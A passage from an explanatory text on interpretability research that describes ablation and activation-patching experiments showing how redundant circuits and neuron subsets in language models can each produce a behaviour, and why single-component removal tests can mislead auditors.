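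The same study shows how removing one connection at a time can miss connections that matter. Three connections alone achieved 86.7% accuracy. In the full model, removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. Guessing would give 50%, so the damaged model usually chose the wrong name, which means the intervention did more than remove information. The three connections seemed indispensable as a group. Removing them from circuits found earlier cut average accuracy to 52.3%, and searches that excluded them found no circuit above 80%. But when the researchers split the sentences by the order of the names, they found accurate circuits for each order that used none of the three.

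Yavuz tested every subset of 12 neurons instead of searching for the best subset. The work built on a demonstration in Cammarata's essay on neurons, where removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a question about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Simba is the main character, and Scar killed his father. In three smaller models, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their values from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step (Simba in the *Lion King* example). The models then preferred the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while random neurons never had this effect.

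Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the model's preferred answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less sure of its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line between these groups after seeing some of the results. Whether a group of neurons looks unique therefore depends partly on how close the model already was to changing its answer.

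Alternative circuits that pass one test may still differ on others. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that different defensible analysis choices produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Auditors can use such differences to narrow down the candidates.

Méloux and colleagues recommend richer interventions when several pathways are each sufficient for a behaviour. Suppose the output is max(a, b), and a and b are always equal in normal runs. Three explanations fit those runs: the output depends on a, on b, or on whichever is larger. Removing a rules out the first, because the output doesn't fall, and removing b rules out the second. These two results reveal the redundancy if the auditor also knows that removing both parts lowers the output to zero, though on their own they seem to show that neither part matters. Nobody can run every such test in a large network.
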